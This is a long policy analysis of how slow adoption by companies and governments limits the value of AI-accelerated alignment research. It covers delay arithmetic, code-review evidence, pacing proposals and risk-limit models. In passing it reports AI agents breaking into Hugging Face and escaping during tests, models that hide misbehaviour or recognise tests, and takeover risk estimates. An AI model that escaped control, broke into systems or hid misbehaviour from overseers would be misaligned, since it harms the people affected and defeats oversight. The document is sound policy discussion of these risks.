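Opponents of state laws warn that companies will have to follow many conflicting rules. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that this could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness. So far the risk of conflict looks modest for frontier safety, because New York and Illinois built on California's approach. But the risk could grow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states disagree on definitions and scope, details that have often held up legislation.

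Another objection is that reporting can become a formality. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation points out that large developers must by default file summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter, even when nothing has changed. If officials do not analyse the reports, they could hide real dangers. This is a reasonable worry about an emergency office that had not finished its reporting system a month after the law took effect. It is also a reason to hire people who can analyse the reports, which would make the law more expensive but not necessarily slower.

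Supporters of binding rules reply that companies should not judge their own safety. Bauer-Kahan said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework". Experience with voluntary promises supports her. Several companies missed the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks, and Anthropic was unwilling to bind itself alone, whereas a legal duty would also apply to its competitors.

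The strongest reason for caution is that a rule can preserve a mistake. If a law had required developers to add alignment papers to training data, as many researchers once wanted, it would have taken years to correct. SB 53 avoids this problem by prescribing no methods, but that also lets a careless developer comply by accurately describing weak safeguards. Rules that require developers to test models, report incidents or admit outside evaluators are less likely to become outdated than rules that dictate how to train models, and most current American proposals are of the first kind.

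### Britain

Britain relied on voluntary access to AI models before it began planning a law, and it still does. Its AI Security Institute tests models that developers choose to share, sometimes before release. The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release, so a developer that disliked one evaluation could decline the next.

In July 2024 the British government said it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models. Almost 26 months later, its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. The following week, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Until Parliament passes such a law, British testers depend on what companies offer them. A developer might not think to offer a research model it does not plan to release, like the one mainly responsible for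 the Hugging Face break-in.

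## Does faster research help if adoption stays slow?

AI agents can already find some alignment methods in days, but companies have taken months or years to adopt new methods, and legislators have usually taken longer. Three simple calculations help show when faster research would still make people safer. Their numbers are illustrative unless credited to a source.

### Adding up the delay

The simplest calculation follows a single finding. Let R be the time the research takes, s the factor by which AI speeds it up, and A the time everything after the research takes. Then:

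total delay = R/s + A

Suppose research takes 12 months and AI makes it ten times faster, so it now takes 1.2 months. If the later steps take 6 months, the total delay falls from 18 months to 7.2, a cut of 60%. If they take 36 months, the total falls from 48 months to 37.2, a cut of 22.5%. The saving is 10.8 months in both cases, and even instant research could not save more than 12. In the slower case, a company that halved the later steps but kept doing research at the old speed would need 30 months, about seven months less than a company with tenfold faster research.

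Computer scientists know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run if only part of it speeds up.

The formula leaves out how much AI models improve before developers adopt a finding. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. If researchers tested a method on models that could handle two-hour tasks, then after a 12-month lag, or three doublings, developers would first use it on models that can handle 16-hour tasks. After a 36-month lag, or nine doublings, the models could handle tasks of 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The method might still work, but somebody would have to check, which would add to the delay.

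### Research against a deadline

Some results may also arrive too late to matter, and adding up the delay doesn't account for that. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra said it might take only 12 months to get from AI that automates AI research to AI that people can't control. Cotra advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time and now works at METR, according to Wiblin. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, disputes the reasoning behind similar forecasts of a critical period of 6 to 12 months in which most alignment work would happen.

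If there is such a period, developers need to adopt a safety method before it ends. The usable window is the part of the period whose results they can still adopt in time. For a period of W months and an adoption lag of L months:

usable research = s × max(0, W − L)

The "max" means the result cannot fall below zero. The result is measured in months of research at today's speed. If the period lasts 12 months and the lag is 9, only research from the first 3 months is usable. Doubling the speed of research raises the usable amount from 3 to 6, while halving the lag raises it to 7.5.

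| Adoption lag in a 12-month period | Usable research today | If research is twice as fast | If the lag is half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| 8 months | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 months | 3 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 24 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a period of length W and an adoption lag of L, halving the lag is better than doubling the speed of research if W − L/2 is greater than 2(W − L), which means that the lag is longer than two-thirds of the period. If the lag is shorter than that, doubling the speed is better. If the lag is at least as long as the period, faster research adds nothing within the period.

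Shortening the adoption lag is also worth more when research is faster. At today's speed, cutting a nine-month lag by one month adds one month of usable research. If AI has made research ten times faster, the same cut adds as much research as ten months produce today. So a developer that expects its research to speed up has more reason to work on adoption.

Some of the lags measured so far are shorter than 12 months, and others are not. Anthropic took four months or less to use three methods its own staff had worked on, which would leave at least eight months of a 12-month period. Google took 12 months to adapt Constitutional AI, and OpenAI took 32 to publish a sycophancy test, so neither would have finished before the period ended. A new law on the European timetable would take 64 months, over four years too long.

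The sharp deadline is a simplification, because nobody would know the date in advance and a method that arrived late could still help if no disaster had happened. Researchers can also start with the most urgent problems. With an 11-month lag and tenfold speed, the first month would produce ten months' worth of research, possibly including the most important result. Faster research is therefore still valuable as long as there is some time, even if short, when new results can be adopted before the deadline.

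### More methods than a developer can absorb

A developer may also be unable to adopt new methods as fast as researchers finish them, the problem Shah described at Google DeepMind. Suppose a developer can adopt four methods a year. If researchers produce two, it adopts both. If AI raises their output to 20, the developer adopts four and 16 wait. Ten times as much research has only doubled adoption, and after another year at this rate 32 methods would be waiting.

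But the developer can now choose the best methods, so the benefit more than doubles. Suppose the value of each method is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 points. Two methods are then worth an average total of 100 points, and the best four of 20 are worth about 352. Another tenfold increase, to 200 methods, would raise the value of the best four to only about 395. A developer that can't tell good methods from bad and picks four at random gets 200 points on average, however many there are to choose from.

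Choosing methods also takes time. Suppose a safety team has 44 working weeks a year and needs one week to assess a method and ten to put it into production. If researchers offer four methods, the team can assess and adopt them all. If they offer 20 and the team assesses every one, it has 24 weeks left, enough to adopt two. It would do best to assess 14 and adopt the top three, which would be worth 260 points on average. The extra research still helps, but the team has to leave six methods unassessed, and one of those may be the best.

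### What happened to code review

Nobody has measured such a queue for alignment methods. The nearest evidence comes from software companies, where AI has made programming much faster but people still review much of the code. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague usually checks it before it goes into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it in the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

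Waiting times rose at first but did not keep growing as they would in a simple queue. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took at least about 66 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merging. Waiting times then fell because the company let more changes skip human review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

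Human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number with comments still rose to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39). Careful review thus seems to have grown only about as fast as the number of reviewers. Changes that received such a review still moved slowly. The slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours before the surge, 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026.

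The code did not get obviously worse. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before and were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. caution that these measures miss many defects and do not show whether the code will be hard to maintain. They studied one company, which paid for unlimited use of AI tools and let developers decide when to start using them, so the increase in output is probably near the upper end of what other companies could expect.

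An AI developer could clear a queue of safety methods in the same way, by letting automated tools approve more of them. Its adoption lag would fall, which would look like progress from outside. But the risk would be greater than for most software. Programmers can often find and reverse a faulty change once something breaks. A training method that teaches a model to hide its misbehaviour may cause no visible fault to alert anyone.

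Developers also sped up gradually, submitting about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI and doubling their output after about nine months. A research team that learned at that pace would reach full speed only for the last three months of a 12-month critical period, and results from those months would come too late if adoption lagged by three months or more. Agents that work largely on their own might require less adjustment from the people around them, but those people would still have to learn which results to trust.

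Programmers disagree about how much code people should still review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Others would have people review only selected concerns or make the final decision to merge. Requiring human review of everything doesn't guarantee careful review, because reviewers with too much to read can get tired and skim.

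### From written code to finished software

Pull requests are only one step toward a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that people can use.

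The gain therefore shrank at every stage. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with further effort, such as review. How much of a gain gets through depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for review. At that value, the effect of an earlier stage's gain on the next stage is:

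output gain = [θ × G^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here G is the gain at the earlier stage, and θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so would an unlimited amount. The 0.5 is illustrative, but the gain has an upper limit for any θ below 1, provided that the earlier stage's output and human effort at the next stage are poor substitutes for each other and that human effort stays the same.

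The formula may be too pessimistic, because people can move some of their time from writing code to reviewing it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers rose by half. Demirer and colleagues also note that AI could write better code that needs less review, or take over some of the later work.

In the model, an improvement of a given size adds more to final output if it comes at a later stage, because it passes through fewer bottlenecks. If alignment research works similarly, doubling a developer's capacity to test methods in production training would do more than doubling the number of ideas available to test. Nobody has estimated the elasticity for alignment research, so the software figure is better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size.

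Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store or the software site SourceForge, although most of these stores received more new apps. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may have needed more time to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which from their data. If safety methods went unused, the same uncertainty would apply, because the methods could be weak or developers could have not tried them yet.

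### Institutions, evaluation and preparation

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that structural barriers hold back automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes an assumption behind the forecasts of a critical period, that more capable AI will do proportionately more alignment research and so speed up research as the risks grow. If the paper is right, slow institutions would reduce s as well as lengthen L, and a developer could get a much more capable model without getting much more safety research out of it.

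The software evidence partly supports this, since one company needed months of practice and a new review process to double its output. But Anthropic's agents beat human researchers on some alignment tasks within days, without a large new institution to support them. Those tasks had clear scores, so institutions may matter less for research that is easy to judge.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, people mainly check whether a number improved, such as how often a model cheats. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which experts ask whether an experiment was sound and what its results mean. Conceptual research has neither experiments nor formal proofs to settle disputes, so people have to think the arguments through. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record with this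 kind of research, citing philosophy and predictions about the future.

Adoption lags should therefore differ by type of research, even within one company. A developer could test a method for reducing cheating within days, but might argue for months over whether a theory of deception applies to its next model. Faster research would help most with methods that developers can test quickly.

Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful, because AI agents could first automate the experimental work and use those experiments to develop better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, one AI system might point out flaws in another's argument, or researchers might study whether a model trained on problems they can check also behaves well on problems they can't. He acknowledges that nobody knows how far such help can go. A large team of crowd workers, for instance, would probably struggle to judge new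 work in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them.

Companies also have commercial reasons to get better at evaluating research, because they want AI to help with work such as medicine and product design. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this but sees two problems. The improvements may come too late if companies automate AI development before other sciences. Mistakes about safety could also do more harm. A company can repeat a training run that an error spoiled, but it might not get a second chance after wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe.

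Carlsmith suggests that agents could continue working while people evaluate their results and intervene only if they find a problem. This would make research much faster, because people can discard a bad result later. It would save less time before a release, because the developer needs the results evaluated before users get the model.

Even good evaluation would not be enough if a company gave safety work too little time, computing power or staff. Carlsmith considers this a very serious risk and says he has no clever solution. Cotra thinks it is the most likely way for companies' plans to fail. Companies say they will use AI to make later AI safe, but have not said how much of their AI labour they will assign to this task. She imagines a company with AI systems equivalent to 100,000 very capable people that assigns only 100 to safety. That might be more safety researchers than it had before,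 but the other 99,900 would mostly be making AI more powerful.

Cotra doubts that a large company would make such a change suddenly, and would prefer that the company increase safety's share gradually as its models improve. She expected similar trouble at Open Philanthropy. Grant proposals there usually started with a junior employee and passed through two to four layers of approval. The organisation had no established process for quickly spending a billion dollars on AI labour, even if that became the right decision.

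She advises starting early on work that will take a long time however capable AI becomes, such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines against engineered diseases. AI may be able to design a better mask before it can help anyone manufacture billions of them. She expects AI to improve fastest where it gets quick feedback, so it may write a good plan long before it can manage the people and machines needed to carry it out.

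Preparing before the critical period is also worthwhile because the work doesn't use up any of the usable window. If a developer spends two years beforehand cutting its lag from nine months to three, it has nine usable months of a 12-month period instead of three, which justifies the preparation even though it takes twice as long as the period itself.

Lengthening the period could help even more. Cotra would like the transition from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI to take ten years or longer instead of one. With the same nine-month lag and research at today's speed, a ten-year period would leave 111 usable months instead of three. Developers might also slow their safety research, but they would have to slow it 37-fold to lose the whole advantage.

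### If AI spreads slowly

Some researchers doubt that the critical period will be so short. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University describe AI as a normal technology, whose effects depend on how quickly people and organisations learn to use it. Cotra, who disagrees with the slow view, gives several reasons why people hold it. Growth in the richest economies has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, even as electricity, television and computers spread. People have repeatedly expected a new technology to speed up growth. Plans that look simple on paper also usually run into unforeseen obstacles.

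People who favor opposite AI policies can want a similar pace of change. According to Cotra, those who want to speed AI up often expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and hope to shorten this to 35. Those who fear a catastrophe may expect a transition of about a year, and want to stretch it to ten.

A slower transition makes a long adoption lag less serious. If W is 120 months and L is 36, there are 84 usable months. Doubling the speed of research would make those months equivalent to 168 at the original speed, while halving the lag would raise the usable months only to 102. Someone who expects a slow transition therefore has more reason to welcome faster research. The institutions that delay safety methods would also delay many harmful uses of AI, giving society time to respond.

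Slow adoption of AI gives less protection against risks inside AI companies. Slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. The critical period may therefore be longer for misuse by the public than for loss of control during a company's own tests.

### Fewer adopters and easier adoption

Only a few developers build the most capable models, which is one reason for optimism. If the main danger is that such a model escapes control, its developer can reduce the risk without waiting for a law or for thousands of other companies to act. The relevant lag may then be a few months. With a lag of four months in a 12-month period, faster research is clearly useful, and doubling its speed helps more than halving the lag would.

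The benefit of faster research depends on whether partial adoption helps. If each model could cause harm independently, every developer that adopts a safeguard removes part of the risk. If criminals can choose the least protected model, the safeguard works fully only when all developers have adopted it. Suppose there are five developers, and each has an independent 80% chance of adopting it in time. The chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or about 33%. When criminals can choose among models, the slowest developer's lag determines when the safeguard works fully, so the short lags recorded at Anthropic give little reassurance.

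Better research could also make adoption easier, and AI can do some of the adoption work, although the calculations so far have held the later steps fixed. In the 36-month example, suppose AI can speed up 24 months of engineering and tests fourfold but can't shorten the other 12 months of training runs, consultations and decisions. The later steps would then take 18 months (24/4 + 12), and the total delay with tenfold faster research would fall from 37.2 months to 19.2. The fixed 12 months would make up almost two-thirds of the remaining delay.

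Researchers can also look for methods that are easier to adopt. Developers have fewer reasons to reject a method that needs less data or does less damage to a model's other skills. OpenAI has already saved time by reusing code and data. For automated research, such savings are still mostly unproven, because Chen and colleagues left out several checks that a developer would have to run itself.

Spending less time checking automated results would be reasonable if they had become more reliable. But the software company reduced human review because its reviewers could not keep up, and the AI tools that replaced them have had little testing. A shorter adoption lag could result from more reliable results or from overloaded reviewers, and the dates alone would not show which.

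## What can shorten the adoption stage?

Developers and governments can shorten adoption by giving more of the work to AI systems, or by making some decisions before the research results arrive. They can also slow the development of more capable models, which leaves more time for every step without making any of them shorter.

### AI labour for tests, drafts and checks

AI agents could do much of the work that follows a published finding. They could repeat the experiments on other models, fit the method into a company's code and rerun the company's usual tests. They could also check whether a company follows its own rules, as OpenAI's automatic detector did when it searched past training runs for graders that had seen models' written reasoning.

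Governments have started to use AI for the paperwork of making rules. In May 2025 the British government announced the first live use of Consult, a tool that sorts replies to public consultations by theme. The Scottish Government tried it on more than 2,000 replies about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, and the results were nearly identical to those of officials who sorted them by hand. The British government estimated that such analysis takes officials 75,000 days a year. However, the British government was assessing its own tool, and sorting replies is easier than deciding what to do about them.

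ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Transportation Department also planned to speed up drafting by writing rules with Google's Gemini, with complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days. But at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, workplace visits, surveys and talks with employers took up much of the time before a proposal. Employers would still need weeks to answer a survey even if an AI system wrote it in minutes.

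Other steps have a fixed length. An international standard usually takes about three years, or 156 weeks, and the two votes by national members take 20 of those weeks. If AI halved the other 136, the standard would take 88 weeks, or about 20 months. To save that much, AI would have to help committee members write the text and settle their disagreements, and standards bodies have published little evidence that it can.

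AI can also create work for whoever handles the next step. Companies and campaign groups can use it to send more and longer comments on a draft rule, and an American agency that ignores a significant comment risks losing in court.

Compliance checks look more promising, because they recur with every model and the law usually sets no minimum length for them. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that AI could help outside auditors who work inside companies. An AI auditor could read confidential code and then have its memory erased, so a company would have less reason to fear leaks to a rival. But an AI auditor closely related to the model it examines may share that model's blind spots.

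### A decision within a day

RECOVERY, a medical trial from the start of the covid-19 pandemic, shows how much time people can save by preparing for a result. Researchers at Oxford enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after drafting the plan. They randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several treatments. The treatments shared a comparison group, and the researchers could add or drop a treatment without starting a new trial. Doctors filled in short forms, and much of the follow-up data came from national health records.

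One of the treatments was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades against other conditions. The trial gave it to 2,104 patients and compared them with 4,321 who received usual care. The researchers had chosen the main outcome, death within 28 days, in advance. Their published report, *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, gives these death rates:

| Patients' condition when they joined | Dexamethasone | Usual care |
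|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Receiving oxygen without a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Receiving neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Among patients on ventilators, the drug prevented about one death for every eight people treated (1 ÷ 0.121). Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit. Their death rate was higher with the drug than without it, which may have been chance but was a good reason not to give the drug to everyone.

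The researchers announced the result on 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined, and Britain's chief medical officers recommended the drug to hospitals the same day. American treatment guidelines recommended it nine days later. The World Health Organization had advised against routine use of such steroids. It changed its guidance on 2 September, 78 days after the announcement, once it could pool the result with those of other trials.

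Britain could act within a day because of earlier decisions. The chief medical officers had urged hospitals to enrol patients in the trial, so many of the doctors who would use the drug already knew the study. The government had bought enough dexamethasone for more than 200,000 people in case the trial succeeded. The drug was already on the market, so nobody had to wait for a new approval or a new factory.

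AI developers could copy the design of the trial. They could agree on a set of tests and reserve a realistic training run every few months for promising methods. Comparing all the methods against one shared model would save computing power. Testing four methods separately takes eight training runs, because each method needs its own comparison run without it, but sharing one comparison run reduces the total to five. OpenAI's check of alignment pretraining already worked this way on a small scale.

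The comparison with medicine fails in several ways. Doctors agreed that fewer deaths meant success, but AI researchers have no equally clear measure of whether a model is aligned. Thousands of patients were dying, so medical researchers could detect a difference within weeks, whereas nobody can count AI catastrophes to see whether a safeguard prevents them. Unlike patients, some models may behave differently because they recognise a test. Hospitals could all use the same tablets, while each developer has to fit a new training method into its own system. RECOVERY is therefore a better guide to filters, monitors and tests for common misbehaviour than to methods against rare and hidden dangers.

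### Triggers, powers and reserved resources

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends similar preparation for governments. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This could save years if a government would otherwise start hiring experts only after a disaster, but it saves little time if the government can't agree on when to use that capacity.

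A written trigger is supposed to settle in advance when a requirement takes effect. A law might require independent tests once a model can do a certain task, or stronger monitoring after a certain kind of incident. But someone has to define the task or the incident, and that can cause its own delay. The United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

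The institute found another weakness in a proposed framework that would require a federal evaluation before each frontier AI release. The evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but the public gets little protection unless the agency has enough staff and tools to finish on time.

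Legislators can also delegate the power to update a rule, as the EU did when it let the Commission change the AI Act's compute threshold. An agency with this power could add a newly validated test to a required list without waiting for another law. A later government could use the same power to remove the test, so the law would need to limit what the agency may change.

Reserving computing power for safety research could shorten the wait for realistic tests. In 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for aligning superintelligence. The economist Li Gan discusses such promises in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Outsiders can measure computing power and tell whether a company is training a model or serving customers, but it is harder for them to tell safety research from capability research,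 which makes models more able.

To discourage companies from using the reserved share of computing power to improve their products, the AI Futures Project would require them to publish the results and most of the code from it. A company that did product work with this share would then be paying for improvements its rivals could use. But the requirement would also make companies reluctant to use their real production code, which validation most needs. The group therefore suggests starting with about 5% of computing power, allowing exceptions for sensitive code, and raising the share to perhaps 25% once the arrangement works.

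The reserved computing power can come from customers, who then get less service while new models arrive on schedule, or from capability research, which delays new models and so gives safety research more time. In Gan's calculations, which source involves the smaller loss depends mainly on how much extra service customers would get once the capability research is finished.

Governments also need to see what happens inside companies before a release, or a trigger may be met without anyone outside noticing. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* asks developers to publish how far they have automated their own research. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can evaluate advanced models and keep policymakers informed, and argues that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. The European Commission learned of some escapes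 by AI agents from the press, so even prompt and complete reports would be an improvement.

Some of this preparation requires few resources. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies and the government choose auditors now and agree on what the auditors may see. Like the early purchase of dexamethasone, this work would be partly wasted if nobody needed it, but negotiating access during an emergency could take months.

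### An extra year or two

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that spending more on preventing risks is no longer enough, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that prevention can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei worried that AI increasingly helps build its successors, and that a more capable system could do far more damage than the agents that broke into Hugging Face. He thought misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months.

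He asked for "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". Companies would still train new models, but would use the time for alignment, studying what happens inside models and longer tests. He also wanted them to set common standards while legislators worked on laws, because laws take time. Some agreements between companies would need government support, since they might otherwise be illegal.

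An extra year would be very valuable if adoption is slow. If adoption takes nine months, extending a 12-month critical period by a year would raise the amount of usable research from three months' worth to 15. This holds only if developers keep adopting findings during the extra year rather than just collecting more papers.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation. They include a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a requirement for embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei has to assume careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If alignment instead needs a discovery that nobody is close to making, a year or two of better practice may not be enough.

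### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project had published more detailed proposals a month before Amodei's first essay. It described four ways for the American government to slow development, roughly from the simplest to the hardest:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their most capable models and use their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on published safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research.
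- Companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
- Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company, and the government limits it to, for example, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month.

The group recommends choosing either the second or the third option, and considers the fourth the best if a government can carry it out well. The fourth would do most to speed up adoption, because a company near the limit could continue only by lowering its assessed risk, which means putting safeguards into use. The 25% share would pay for research whether or not anyone adopted the results. The nine-month rule would give developers and the public time to find problems in a model before it helped to build the next one.

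A monthly risk limit of 1% is still very high. If three companies each reached it every month, their combined risk would be about 40% after 17 months (1 − 0.97^17). The group compares this with the US limit for aircraft, which is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It based the 1% on its own guesses of the risk of AI takeover, which were 75% at full speed and about 40% under the limit, while staying ahead of China.

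The proposal depends on people who can estimate such risks, and nobody has a tested way to do so. The group expects companies to press assessors for lower figures, and warns that a government could use a subjective score to punish a company it disliked. Assessors might also reward measures that reduce next month's risk and undervalue research that helps later. A limit on computing power is cruder, but an auditor can check it and a company can see that its rivals face the same rule.

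### When delay gives protection

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), first released in October and revised in November, models when such a slowdown would work. A company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces the danger from every later model:

growth of S per month = a × σ × y

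hazard per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

In the first equation, a is the productivity of safety research, σ is a fixed rate, and y rises with the share of computing power spent on safety. The hazard is the monthly rate at which people lose control of AI, given that they have not already lost it. The danger of running the current model is h, and the danger of moving to a stronger one is k. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

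Slowing down adds risk in this model because the company spends more months running each dangerous system. It also reduces risk, mainly by giving safety research time to raise S. When Gan sets the productivity of safety research to zero, the limits on computing power delay the final model by a year and raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%.

A 12-month pause at the very start lowers the probability by almost five percentage points, even when the research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves through the most dangerous stage faster. This reduction depends on faster progress not being disproportionately dangerous.

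Gan's main example uses the AI Futures Project's guesses. Going from AI that automates all programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts takes 18 months at full speed. A regulator wants to keep the combined hazard of all companies below 4.9% a month and to finish no more than 12 months late, so development can take up to 30 months. Without safety research, running the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. Even if the company used all its computing power for safety research, it would need 17.2 months to learn enough. The regulator can therefore meet both goals only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30).

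A company can come close to this minimum by spending the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then following the original development schedule. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it needs only an eighth to keep up with that schedule and can use the rest for safety. This policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but customers get no service until the 30 months are over.

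In Gan's equations, new knowledge lowers the hazard as soon as researchers produce it, with no adoption delay, and this holds in all ten of the paper's variations on how safety research works. The productivity figure comes from the AI Futures Project's guess about how far regulation could reduce risk, which may already allow for some slowness in adoption. But the model can't distinguish productive researchers whose company is slow to use their work from less productive ones whose company uses it at once.

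If a finding takes L months to reach the company's models, findings from the last L months of the period come too late. The minimum productivity then becomes 17.2 ÷ (30 − L), assuming no earlier findings are waiting when the period starts.

| Adoption lag | Minimum productivity, compared with Gan's assumption |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| 3 months | 64% |
| 6 months | 72% |
| 9 months | 82% |
| 12 months | 96% |
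| 13 months | 101% |

With a lag of 13 months, the company could not keep both promises even if research were as productive as Gan assumes. The actual requirement would be higher, because the company also has to use some computing power for development.

The lag also strengthens the case for slowing down early. In Gan's example, three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in about the last three months. A company that took nine months to adopt each finding would be using all the research from a pause at the start well before then, but if it paused just before the dangerous stage, it would adopt much of the research too late.

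Gan finds that an early pause is usually best even without a lag. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early findings lose much of their value. In that case, it is best to start a 12-month pause after about nine months.

These figures describe an example and don't estimate the real danger. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median risk estimate was 5 to 10%. Starting from a lower risk doesn't change the minimum productivity if the regulator lowers the permitted hazard in proportion, but it does change how much delay people might reasonably accept.

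### Rivals who don't slow down

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn much from American models and would have less to copy. On that estimate, the United States could take one of Amodei's two extra years without an agreement and not be overtaken. The second would depend on China also slowing down, or on better protection against copying and theft.

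If one country slows down alone, the total danger to the world can also increase. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leading country that slows down under a monthly limit on risk while its rival continues at full speed. The limit reduces the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the combined probability for both countries, because it slows the leader most near the end, when the rival can catch up and build very capable models of its own. Limits on computing power spread the delay more evenly and avoid this result.

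An agreement between countries to pause development would help, but it may not last. Computing power keeps growing during a joint pause, so the longer it goes on, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frontier. In Gan's example, cooperation remains worthwhile for about 19 months. Halving the cost of checking on the other country extends that to almost 32 months, so better inspection tools could prolong a pause more than a promise to pause for longer would.

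In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Elon Musk supported the idea but thought that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Delaying a release gives developers time to add safeguards for users, but it does much less about a model that escapes during the company's own tests.

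### Choosing which step to shorten

The remedies work on different parts of the delay, so a developer or government first needs to know where its time goes.

| Remedy | Where it saves time | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour | Replication, engineering, drafting and compliance checks | Full training runs, public comment periods, votes and disagreements |
| Decisions in advance | Waiting for approval, money, access or legal powers | The time needed to get reliable evidence |
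| Slower development | Nowhere, but more findings arrive in time | The length of every step |

AI labour would help a company whose engineers have a long list of approved methods to install, but would do little for one whose managers can't agree on whether a method is worth the cost. Deciding in advance helps the second company more, because its managers can agree on what evidence they require before they know which method will provide it. Slowing development helps in both cases, but needs far more agreement outside the company.

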